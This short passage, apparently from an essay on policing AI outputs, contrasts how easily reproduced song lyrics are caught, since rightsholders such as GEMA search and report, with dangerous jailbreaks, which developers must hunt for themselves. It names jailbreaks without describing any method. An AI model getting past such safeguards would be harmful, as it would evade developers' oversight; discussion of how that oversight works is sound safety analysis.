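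Lyrics are comparatively easy to catch with either approach because the rightsholder has the correct text, can search for it with ordinary prompts and has a strong incentive to report a match. For most dangerous jailbreaks, the developer has to do more of the searching itself because no organization like GEMA is checking the answers.
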